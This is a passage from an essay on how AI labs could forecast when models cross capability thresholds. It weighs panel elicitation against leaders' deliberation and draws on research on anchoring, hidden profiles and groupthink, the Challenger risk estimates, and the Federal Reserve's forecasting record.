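A facilitator can have access to a company without being independent of it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. These objections are less serious for a facilitator than for an auditor, because a facilitator combines other people's numbers by a rule fixed in advance. But a company that dislikes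 the forecasts can still end the arrangement, unless a law or its own board prevents it.

### Delay, false precision and overrides

A full exercise takes time that a lab may not have. GSK's sessions typically take half a day, so eight experts and two facilitators would spend about 50 hours in total, including the experts' training. That is little compared with the staff time behind a major training run, but too much for every routine decision. A lab could skip the discussion if the first estimates all fell on the same side of the action threshold and the experts' reasons showed that they were all relying on the same evidence. In an emergency, leaders could pause the work first and then use the panel to decide how long to pause it.

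Critics can also object that "20%" looks more exact than anyone's knowledge of the next model. Leaders should therefore see all eight revised estimates: five above 15%, two at 15% and one below. If the disagreement depends on a single assumption, the panel can give a forecast for each case, as GSK's panel did. Suppose the panel thinks the results from the unreleased run are equally likely to hold up or fail without hints, and forecasts 32% if they hold up and 8% if they fail. The combined forecast is still 20%, but leaders now know to order a test without hints before they decide.

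A lab can also measure how much a forecast depends on who is on the panel. Kahneman and colleagues recommend a "noise audit", in which people with the same job judge the same case separately. In these audits, the judgments of supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50% or more. If two panels read the same dossier and one estimated 10% and the other 25%, leaders should not treat either number as precise.

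Words can also give a false impression of certainty. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said only that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the unredacted text, the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. If Anthropic had published a probability that the factor exceeded 2, readers would have seen how close to 2 the company thought it was.

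The hardest objection to answer is that if leaders can override the panel whenever they like, the lab may do what it would have done without one. A written record does not prevent this, but it does show any pattern in the overrides. If leaders had departed from the panel's forecast ten times and lowered the probability every time, a board that saw the record could ask why.

The record is more useful if leaders have to give their own probability when they reject the panel's. In the example, the leaders' 8% would score 0.85 if the model crossed the threshold and 0.01 if it did not, compared with 0.64 and 0.04 for the panel's 20%. After a few dozen resolved questions, the lab would have some evidence of whether its leaders' overrides usually improve the forecast. Major go/no-go decisions are too rare to provide that many questions quickly, so leaders and the panel would also have to forecast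 smaller questions, such as how the next partly trained model will score on a fixed set of tasks.

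## Whether rank, anchors and pressure to agree distort leaders' forecasts

Collecting private estimates before a meeting is worthwhile only if talking first tends to make forecasts worse. Psychologists have described several ways it could. People may defer to rank or confidence, keep quiet about facts that only they know, stay too close to the first number they hear, or stop objecting once the group seems to agree. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others. Most of the experiments used students, and none used the leaders of an AI lab.

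### Rank and confidence

In a typical experiment on advice, people make an estimate, see someone else's and then give a final answer. The weight they put on the advice is

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer),

so a weight of 0 means that they ignored it and 1 that they adopted it.

In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then wrote about a time when they had power over others, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. When they revised their estimates after receiving advice, those who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for the meals group. The group who had written about having power were also more confident in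 their first answers, which were no more accurate than anyone else's. The advice was correct to the nearest dollar, so giving it more weight would have made their final estimates more accurate.

Suppose a leader privately thinks a model has a 10% chance of crossing a capability threshold, and an evaluator says 30%. If the leader gives the evaluator's forecast a weight of 0.28, the leader's revised forecast is 15.6%. With a weight of 0.19, it is 13.8%. A lab that takes a precaution above 15% would act on the first forecast but not the second. A simple average would have given 20%. People in all three groups gave advice far less than half the weight, so feeling powerful only adds to most people's tendency to underweight advice.

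Whether power makes final answers worse is less certain. In another of the experiments, 126 students estimated tuition fees after seeing real answers from earlier participants, which varied in quality. Students who had written about having power missed by $10,015 on average and those who had written about lacking it by $8,748, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.086). The researchers also surveyed 208 people about to start business school, most of them still working full-time. Co-workers rated the more powerful ones as slightly less open to advice, but this link was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for other factors, such as whether co-workers thought the person was a good leader. Co-workers tended to see good leaders as more open to advice.

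*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reported much larger effects on whole teams. In one experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. All three members had the same 45 clues, and another eight were split among them, so they needed to pool what they knew. In half the teams, one member wore a name tag that read "LEADER". When that leader had just written about a trip to the supermarket, 75% of teams found the murderer. When the leader had written about having power, only 25% did. Without the name tag, the writing exercise made little difference. The title did no harm by itself either, but combined with a feeling of power it led the leader to talk more and the others to talk less.

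In another experiment, 38 teams of four chose a chief financial officer from three candidates. None of the teams whose leader had written about power picked the best candidate, compared with 56% of the other teams. The gap disappeared among teams whose leaders were told beforehand that everyone had something unique to contribute.

Labs should not rely much on these results until an independent team repeats the experiments. Harvard concluded that Francesca Gino, a co-author of the paper on powerful leaders, had manipulated data in at least four studies, and it revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct, and this paper was not among the four that Harvard wanted retracted. But she helped collect the data for all three of its experiments, according to Many Co-Authors, a website about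 the data behind her papers. The website relies on co-authors' answers to a questionnaire, as Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, and nobody has vetted those answers. Gino's involvement does not mean that the data are wrong, but the effects are surprisingly large for a few minutes of writing, and the groups were small (12 teams for each of the murder-mystery percentages).

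People can also dominate a group without formal rank. In *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (2009), Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff studied groups of four students solving maths problems from the GMAT, a business-school entrance test. Teammates rated the more dominant members as more competent, though those members were no better at maths. The most dominant quarter gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, according to Anderson's account in Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anybody proposed.

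These groups rarely abandoned the first answer suggested, even though they could check the maths on the spot. Leaders forecasting next year's model can't check their answers that way, so a confident speaker may be even harder to correct.

### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also go wrong when nobody dominates it. Suppose three people are judging whether a model is close to a capability threshold. There are seven signs that it is close and four that it is not, all equally strong. Everyone knows the four reassuring signs and the same one warning, and each person also knows two warnings that the others don't. Each person therefore knows four reassuring signs and only three warnings, although the group as a whole knows all seven warnings.

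Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, created one with three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points, and each of the other two had four. When all four members of a group read everything, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In another version, each member read only two of the best candidate's good points but all four of one rival's. These groups could have pieced together all the information by talking, but only 24% chose the best candidate, about the same as the share of individuals who had preferred that candidate before the discussion.

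Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a chance p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all eight members of a panel know has a 94% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. In the earlier panel example, the person who said 60% had seen results from an unreleased run. Those results might well never have come up in an ordinary meeting, even if nobody was afraid to speak. Stasser and Titus add a second cause, that people mostly mention facts that support what they already prefer.

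Many later experiments found the same thing. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three worked out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

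However, the experimenters arranged the facts so that the shared ones pointed to the wrong answer, and nobody knows how often that happens at an AI lab. If the unreleased results had agreed with the published ones, leaving them out would have done little harm. The groups were also mostly strangers. *Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale) compared strangers with people who knew one another on a task where groups had to identify a suspect. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When some clues were unshared, groups that included people who knew one another did best, because they pooled what they knew, while strangers tended to add up their opinions. Executives who have worked together for years may therefore do better than the students did.

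Collecting independent estimates doesn't solve this problem. If the three people in the example wrote down forecasts in separate rooms, all three would lean towards "not close", and so would their average. They would learn of all seven warnings only by sharing their evidence. Hidden profiles are therefore an argument against both unstructured meetings and surveys that ask only for numbers.

### The first number in the room

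Anchoring is the tendency to give an answer too close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

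The numbers on the wheel differed by 55 points and the answers by 20, or about 36% as much. If an opening remark had the same effect in a lab, estimates would be about 13 points lower when a chief executive began a meeting with "about 5%" instead of "about 40%". Evaluators who have studied the model would probably shift their estimates less than people guessing about the United Nations.

This finding has held up unusually well. The Many Labs project repeated 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants (Klein, 2014, *Data from Investigating Variation in Replicability*). All four of its anchoring questions produced anchoring, with larger effects than in the original study. In one, participants learned either that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York or that it is less than 6,000 miles away, and then estimated the distance. Those anchors were true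 statements, so some of the movement may have been sensible. The wheel of fortune is better evidence of a mistake, because its number was irrelevant to the answer.

Anchors also affect experienced people's estimates. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Northcraft and Neale, 1987), estate agents in Tucson toured a house and valued it. Agents who had seen a higher asking price gave higher valuations, but few mentioned the asking price as something they had considered.

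People move their estimates towards a number they have seen, whether or not it is informative. Moving towards a colleague's estimate can be reasonable because, unlike a random number, it may reflect evidence. In a lab, the anchor might be a figure in a draft risk assessment or the forecast that leaders gave the board last quarter. A survey's wording can also supply an anchor, as may have happened in one of Anthropic's staff surveys. The action threshold could be an anchor too. If panel members know that the lab will take a precaution above 15%, some of them will start from 15% and adjust, so the facilitator has good reason not to tell them the threshold.

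### Groupthink

*Victims of Groupthink* (1972), by the psychologist Irving Janis, makes the best-known argument that close-knit leaders talk themselves into bad decisions. It examines American fiascos such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis theorized that members of a cohesive group come to value agreement more than assessing the alternatives realistically. The danger is greatest when the group is cut off from outsiders, under stress and led by someone who makes a preference known early. Members then censor their own doubts, pressure dissenters and take silence for consent.

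This resembles what critics fear in an AI lab, but the theory has less support than its fame suggests. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, objected that most of the evidence came from decisions already known to have failed. A researcher who knows that an invasion failed can easily find signs of undue agreement in the discussions that preceded it, and successful groups may have shown the same signs. Few experiments had tested more than part of the theory. James Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, was more sympathetic and thought the theory had prompted useful research, but the experiments in the review gave little support to Janis's central claim that cohesion is to blame.

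In an experiment published in 1977, Matie Flowers trained some leaders to state their preferred solution at the start of a meeting and others to hold back until everyone had spoken. Teams whose leaders held back proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members already knew one another made no clear difference. A lab's leaders therefore needn't worry about getting on too well, but they should be careful about when they give their opinions.

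### The shuttle estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report about the shuttle's reliability. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

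Feynman also ran what amounts to a small structured elicitation, described in *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988). At a meeting with three engineers and their manager, he asked each to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. Two engineers gave answers of about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that the chance could not be quantified and, when pressed, gave a figure equivalent to 1 in 100,000.

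The flight record strongly supports the engineers' estimate. The chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights was 22% if the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, and 0.025% if it was 1 in 100,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

This is an example of leaders and staff in the same organisation holding very different forecasts, but we can't tell from it whether a meeting caused the difference. Managers may have had the low figure from the start, and Feynman suspected that NASA wanted to reassure the government to protect its funding. Feynman also questioned the engineers after the accident, when they had good reason to be pessimistic. Hindsight doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because a safety official had earlier counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 25. The case is also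 famous because the managers were wrong, and launches that went well despite engineers' objections don't get the same scrutiny.

The night before the launch is a clearer example of pressure. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals might fail. NASA officials objected. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company reversed its advice, and a seal failed. But the engineers had already objected openly, and their evidence about cold weather was incomplete. Separate written estimates would have recorded their alarm but would not have stopped a manager from overruling it.

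Combining the forecasts would not have been straightforward either. The mean of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200, which is not far from the record, but the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 3,200, which would have been far too low.

### When other people's answers help

If social influence always made crowds worse, labs should keep their forecasters apart. Two well-known experiments seem to disagree about whether it does.

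Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, paid 144 students in Zurich to answer factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. Students sat in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw none of the others' answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become more accurate.

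Simon Farrell replied in the same year that the individual students had become more accurate, since moving towards the average usually brings a person closer to the truth. Both points are correct, because people can move closer to their mean without moving the mean itself. But this convergence misleads anyone who treats agreement as evidence. Eight estimates between 8% and 12% look far more certain than eight between 2% and 60%, even if people converged only because they saw one another's answers.

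Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence can also improve the combined estimate. They put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and asked them to make estimates from pictures, such as the number of calories in a meal. In some groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw those contacts' average answer. In others, one person was at the centre and everyone else saw only that person's answer. The equal groups became more accurate as they revised their answers. The centralised groups moved towards the central person's answer, whether that made them more or less accurate.

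An invented example shows why the shape of the network matters. Five people estimate that a model will need 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months to reach some ability. Their mean is 8, and the right answer is 12. Each person then moves their estimate halfway towards the figure they see. In the last two rows, the leader sees the average of the other four.

| What people see | Mean afterwards |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees the average of the other four | 8 months |
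| The same, but the person who said 12 doesn't move | 8.5 months |
| Everyone sees only the leader, who said 4 | 6.5 months |
| Everyone sees only the leader, who said 12 | 9.5 months |

Becker and colleagues use the second row to explain the improvement in equal groups. People whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. Rank could break this link between accuracy and reluctance to revise. In the coin experiment, people who felt powerful also held on to their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate than anyone else's. A vice-president who won't move from 5% may know something others don't, or may just be confident because of their rank.

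A meeting in which the chief executive speaks first and everyone else responds is close to the centralised network. It produces the best forecasts of all if the chief executive is the best forecaster in the room, as the last row of the table shows, and the worst otherwise. Discussion helped in the Buenos Aires debates, but they had no chief executive.

### Which effects to guard against, and how

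Anchoring and the neglect of facts that only some members know are the best established of these effects, since many research teams have found them in many groups. There is also good evidence that people give too little weight to advice. Rank plausibly makes these problems worse, but the evidence is thinner, and part of it comes from a paper whose data need checking. Groupthink is more useful as a list of warning signs than as a theory for predicting which groups will fail.

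The easiest measure is to have everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks. This takes a few minutes and prevents the first speaker from anchoring the rest, but it works only if the leader's view is not already known. If the chief executive has published an essay on how soon powerful AI will arrive, participants know that view before they write their estimates, and changing the speaking order cannot remove its influence.

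People should write down their evidence along with their number, especially anything they think the others may not have seen, because a number alone doesn't bring out facts that only one person knows. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, reports that people are more likely to mention such facts if they try to recall relevant information before a meeting, and that groups whose members disagree share more of them. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups using an advocacy procedure raised more facts, both shared and unshared, than groups in free discussion. A facilitator could adapt this by asking the people with the highest and lowest estimates to make their case first.

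Leaders can give their own views last, as in Flowers's experiment, and can open the meeting by saying that each person knows something the others don't. This reminder takes almost no effort, so it is worth using even though the evidence for it comes from the paper with Gino's data.

People who commit to a written estimate early tend to defend it and give too little weight to what they hear next. A combining rule fixed in advance limits this effect because it gives the evaluator's 30% the same weight as the leader's 10%, however stubborn the leader is. Leaders who review the combined forecast can still return to their first number, and whether they should depends on how much more they know than the panel.

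## How much inside knowledge improves a forecast

Leaders who know more than the panel may be right to override it. Researchers have scored past forecasts by central banks, companies and intelligence agencies, which provides some evidence of how much inside knowledge helps. It helps most with forecasts about the near future and about an organisation's own plans. But many of the insiders who forecast well were ordinary staff, and leaders have a mixed record of improving on their staff's forecasts.

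### Central-bank staff against outside forecasters

The staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, write an economic forecast before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for five years. Commercial forecasters predict the same quantities and have a financial reason to be accurate.

Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, found that the staff knew a good deal about inflation that commercial forecasters did not. The working-paper version, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), sets out the test:

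commercial forecaster's error = α + β × (staff forecast − commercial forecast).

The error is actual inflation minus the commercial forecast. If β is 0, the staff forecast adds nothing. If β is 1 and α is 0, the best prediction is the staff forecast, so when the commercial forecast is 4% and the staff forecast is 3%, the best prediction is 3%. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, β was usually between 1 and 1.5, so anyone who had both forecasts should have ignored the commercial one. This was true even when the staff forecast was a month older.

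Romer and Romer thought the Fed staff's advantage came from interpreting information better, since the Fed put far more people and money into forecasting than any commercial firm. Seeing official figures early probably doesn't explain it, because the staff got them at most a few days before everyone else, yet their forecasts were better many quarters ahead. Romer and Romer also doubted that the advantage came from knowing what the Fed would do next, because interest rates take three or four quarters to affect inflation and the staff's forecasts were already better at one or two quarters.

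The Federal Reserve staff's advantage over private forecasters later faded. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) combined staff and private forecasts to predict inflation. The weight on the staff's one-year-ahead forecast was 1.57 in 1974–1991 but 0.28 in 1992–2001, when it was not statistically different from zero. For economic growth a year ahead, the staff's squared error in the later period was 29% larger than the error from always predicting the past average. The staff were still better at estimating inflation in the current quarter, where it helps to have specialists who track details such as changes in state sales taxes.

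The number of staff doesn't explain why only the longer forecasts lost their advantage. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that part of the original advantage came from inside knowledge of the Fed's intentions after all. In 1994 the Fed began to announce its interest-rate moves, and its commitment to low inflation also became clearer, so outsiders could guess its plans about as well as the staff could. AI lab leaders who tell a panel when the next training run will start lose part of their advantage in the same way.

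Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, found that even the staff's short-range advantage in forecasting inflation and growth had weakened by the early 2000s. They link this to better communication by the Fed, which began giving guidance about future interest rates in August 2003. The timing is only suggestive, because they date one of the changes in the staff's current-quarter inflation forecasts to December 2002, with a 90% confidence interval of August 2000 to August 2005.

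Over a longer period, Fed staff and private forecasters were nearly equally accurate. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 staff forecasts made between 1980 and 2019 with the private consensus. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for the private consensus and 1.54 for a simple average of the two. Even an insider with no overall advantage can therefore improve a combined forecast slightly.

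The averages don't show that the staff's largest underestimates of inflation were bigger than those of the private consensus. In the 5% of cases where inflation most exceeded the forecast, it did so by at least 2.17 percentage points for the staff and 1.60 for the private consensus. A lab that fears being surprised by a dangerous model should compare the groups' largest underestimates as well as the average size of their errors.

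Inside knowledge also helps less when events have little precedent. Federal Reserve Board staff badly underestimated how high inflation would go after the Covid pandemic and how long it would last (Peneva, Rudd and Villar, 2025, *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*). The staff had few similar episodes to learn from, and a lab is in much the same position when its next model can do something no earlier model could.

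### Policymakers against their own staff

The Fed's policymakers make their own forecasts after reading the staff's, and they seem to have an advantage over the staff. They have up to two weeks of extra data, can revise their numbers for about a week after the meeting, and set the interest rates that affect the outcome. If they had nothing to add, they could copy the staff's forecasts.

Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, tested whether policymakers improved on the staff's numbers between 1979 and 2001. They fitted

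outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × policymakers' forecast.

If policymakers add useful information, c should be positive.

| Forecast | Weight on staff (b) | Weight on policymakers (c) | Staff's mean squared error | Policymakers' mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Economic growth | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.10 | 1.99 |

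For inflation and unemployment, it was best to ignore the policymakers' forecast. For growth, the results favor the policymakers' forecast, but neither forecast's weight is statistically significant. The difference in squared error is significant only for inflation.

It may seem odd that a forecast only slightly less accurate than another deserves no weight. The reason is that the two groups mostly made the same mistakes. If two forecasts are unbiased and their weights must add up to 1, the best weight on the policymakers' forecast is

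(s² − rsp) / (s² + p² − 2rsp),

where s and p are the typical errors of the staff and the policymakers, and r is the correlation between those errors. The weight is zero when r equals s/p. With the squared errors for inflation, that happens at a correlation of √(0.71/0.89), or about 0.89. Leaders who start from their staff's forecast and adjust it will usually have errors that closely match the staff's, so their adjustments have to be good to be worth anything.

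The adjustments seem to have affected policy. When policymakers forecast inflation one percentage point above the staff's figure, they tended to set interest rates about 0.3 points higher than they usually would have, though this estimate is imprecise. Romer and Romer read the transcripts of three meetings where the gap was especially wide. In July 1979 and February 1982, policymakers expected more inflation than the staff did, but the staff's forecast was closer to the outcome. In February 1991 they expected less, and they were right. Chairman Alan Greenspan had based his view partly on conversations with people in business and on companies' own prices. Leaders sometimes learn things from their contacts that their staff have missed, but a lab can't tell from one success whether its leaders' overrides usually help.

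The evidence against the policymakers' forecasts is weaker for later years. From 1991 to 2001, the second half of the period, the weight on their growth forecast rose to 1.74 and was statistically significant. Christina Romer told the Minneapolis Fed that the study was a "first pass" with limited data. The staff's and policymakers' forecasts were also so similar that the weights are hard to estimate. In later data, Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs the median FOMC forecast* found an average gap of only 0.21 percentage points between the two groups' forecasts of the next year's growth.

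*The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) used more recent forecasts and found that policymakers had begun to improve on the staff's forecasts, especially when conditions were bad or uncertain. But Steil argues in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless* that policymakers' inflation forecasts have been consistently less accurate than the private sector's.

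Policymakers' discussions may contain more information than their numerical forecasts. In *The FOMC versus the Staff*, Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023) used software to measure what policymakers talked about and how optimistic they sounded in almost 40 years of transcripts. Their comments about risks helped predict extreme outcomes, especially for growth. Aromí and Heymann found that the tone of meetings between 2003 and 2012 predicted errors in both staff and private growth forecasts. This is some of the best evidence for leadership deliberation, because labs worry most about extreme outcomes. A lab could have its leaders write down the dangers they discuss, then give that list to the panel before it makes its final estimates.

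None of these studies compares deliberation with structured elicitation. The policymakers wrote individual forecasts, and Romer and Romer usually took the midpoint of the range left after dropping the highest and lowest few. A large professional team produced the staff's forecast together. The studies are therefore evidence about who should forecast, and much weaker evidence about whether forecasters should meet or answer separately.

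### Managers, analysts and employees

Company managers know things about their business that outside analysts cannot see, but they don't always forecast its profits better. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, compared the two groups' forecasts of annual earnings per share. Analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes moved with broad economic factors such as national output or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on actions that outsiders could not easily anticipate, such as the company's response to unusually high stocks of unsold goods. Hutton and colleagues found no sign that analysts knew more than managers about the industry as a whole.

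Managers don't always believe the earnings forecasts they publish, since they may prefer a target the company can easily beat. The study also doesn't show whether the managers knew more than their accountants and sales staff. But the pattern is plausible, and it gives labs a reason to sort their questions by subject before deciding whom to ask.

Executives also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns from executives over ten years. Each forecast gave a range that was supposed to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. Executives who were overconfident about the market were similarly so about their own companies' prospects.

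If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the executives' best guesses, their ranges would have to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of outcomes. A leader with the same bias who predicts that a model will reach some ability in 6 to 10 months would need to widen that range to roughly 2.5 to 13.5 months. This correction is only a rough guide, because the 13,300 forecasts cover just ten years of returns, and one market crash makes thousands of them wrong at once. The study also didn't compare executives with their staff, who may be just as overconfident.

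Prediction markets inside companies provide better evidence about ordinary employees. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, which their 2013 draft names as Koch Industries. The Ford market's forecasts of weekly vehicle sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than those of the company's existing expert forecasters, so the typical error was about 13% smaller. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

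Google and the third firm had no formal expert forecasts to compare with the market. When they set up a market on a quantity such as sales, they asked an expert to divide the possible results into ranges that seemed equally likely. Employees' early trades implied different probabilities, which were more accurate than the expert's. This is a weaker test than the comparison with Ford's professional forecasters, because an expert who draws up ranges for a market may not put much work into them.

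Google's traders were also biased, being too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that this optimism was stronger among new employees and on days when Google's share price was rising. People who sat within a few feet of one another also made similar trades, so a lab that wants independent answers should not pick all eight panel members from the same corner of the office. At the three firms, the biases generally shrank as traders gained experience and less skilled ones dropped out.

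Companies have nevertheless been slow to use these markets. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) advised the lending company Upstart against setting up a general internal market. They thought that academics had overstated the benefits, that good questions were hard to write, and that the markets could cause friction among staff. Collecting employees' forecasts through a short private survey would avoid some of these problems.

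### Analysts with access to secrets

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post that superforecasters in the IARPA tournament had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. People often cite this figure as proof that secret information adds little to a forecast. If that were true, an AI lab could have skilled outsiders make its forecasts without showing them anything confidential.

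The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The superforecasters and analysts differed in skill, motivation and how the organisers combined their answers, as well as in access to secrets. In their review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin attributed much of the gap to better methods of combining forecasts. Secret information could have been quite valuable and still have made less difference than the other factors combined.

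A later study compared two forecasting methods, both used by people with access to classified information. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 reports by professional analysts with a prediction market's forecasts on the same questions. The market ran on a classified network open only to US government intelligence staff. The reports described likelihoods in words, so other experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the writers had meant. The market's probabilities were on average about 11 percentage points closer to the outcomes. For example, if a report implied a 60% chance of an event that then happened, the market's probability might have been 71%.

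Everyone in the study had classified access, so this result can't show that outsiders beat people who have it. It looks more relevant to the choice between deliberation and structured elicitation, because agencies usually discuss and review finished intelligence reports before publishing them, while the market combined individual judgements by a rule.

However, Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, pointed out that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate after they had read the reports. The probabilities they attributed to the reports closely followed their own opinions. The study's results may therefore reflect the readers' opinions as much as the reports' contents. Nobody knows what probabilities the reports' writers would have given.

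Readers forecast well after seeing a report, which suggests that a lab could get forecasts with little effort by giving the evaluators' written findings to several employees and asking each for a probability. The lab would then not have to work out what the writer meant by "somewhat likely".

### Having the information and being in charge

These studies mix two advantages that a lab should consider separately. The first is private information, which staff can have as well as leaders. The second is whatever leaders add because of their position, such as control of the plan, a view across teams or contacts outside the company. The Fed's staff had private information and for years forecast inflation better than outsiders. Its policymakers also had the advantages of their position, but on inflation and unemployment they added nothing measurable to what their staff had told them.

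A lab could measure the effects of inside information and leadership separately by asking three groups the same questions: outside forecasters with only public information, staff who have read the internal results, and leaders who have read them too. Suppose their average Brier scores over 40 questions are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Inside information then seems to improve the score by 0.05, and leadership seems to add nothing. But the outsiders might be worse forecasters, so the lab should also brief a randomly chosen half of them under a confidentiality agreement. If the briefed outsiders score 0.16 and the others 0.20, the information accounts for most of the 0.05 gap.

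Insiders at AI labs have at least three kinds of private knowledge. They can use unreleased models, as OpenAI's staff did when they tested Astra. They see training results, including failed experiments the company will never publish. They also know how much computing power the lab plans to use and when. Evaluators and researchers usually know most about the models and training results, while executives and the people who buy chips know most about the plans.

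Much of this knowledge is less useful for forecasts further ahead. Suppose that insiders know exactly how good the best internal model is, while outsiders are typically off by three months of progress. Suppose also that each month ahead adds 1 to everyone's squared error, where error is measured in months of progress. An insider's typical error for a forecast h months ahead is then √h, and an outsider's is √(9 + h).

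| Months ahead | Insider's typical error | Outsider's typical error | Insider's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 months | 3.5 months | 50% |
| 12 | 3.5 months | 4.6 months | 24% |
| 36 | 6.0 months | 6.7 months | 11% |

The numbers are invented, but the Fed's staff also kept their advantage longest in forecasts of the current quarter. Insiders should therefore have the most influence on decisions about a model already in training. For a three-year security project, a lab loses much less by asking outsiders, and it benefits from hearing people who don't share its assumptions. Insiders would keep their advantage longer if they also knew of a new training method that would speed up progress for years.

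Insiders may know little about rivals. Anthropic's promise to delay in some circumstances depends on whether a competitor will soon have a comparable model, which Anthropic can't learn from its own test results. An engineer who recently worked for the competitor may have a better idea than the chief executive, but a duty of confidentiality may prevent them from using it. Outsiders don't necessarily know more. Similarly, Hutton and colleagues found that analysts had no advantage on industry-wide matters. For this question, a lab should probably combine forecasts from insiders and outsiders and keep the range wide.

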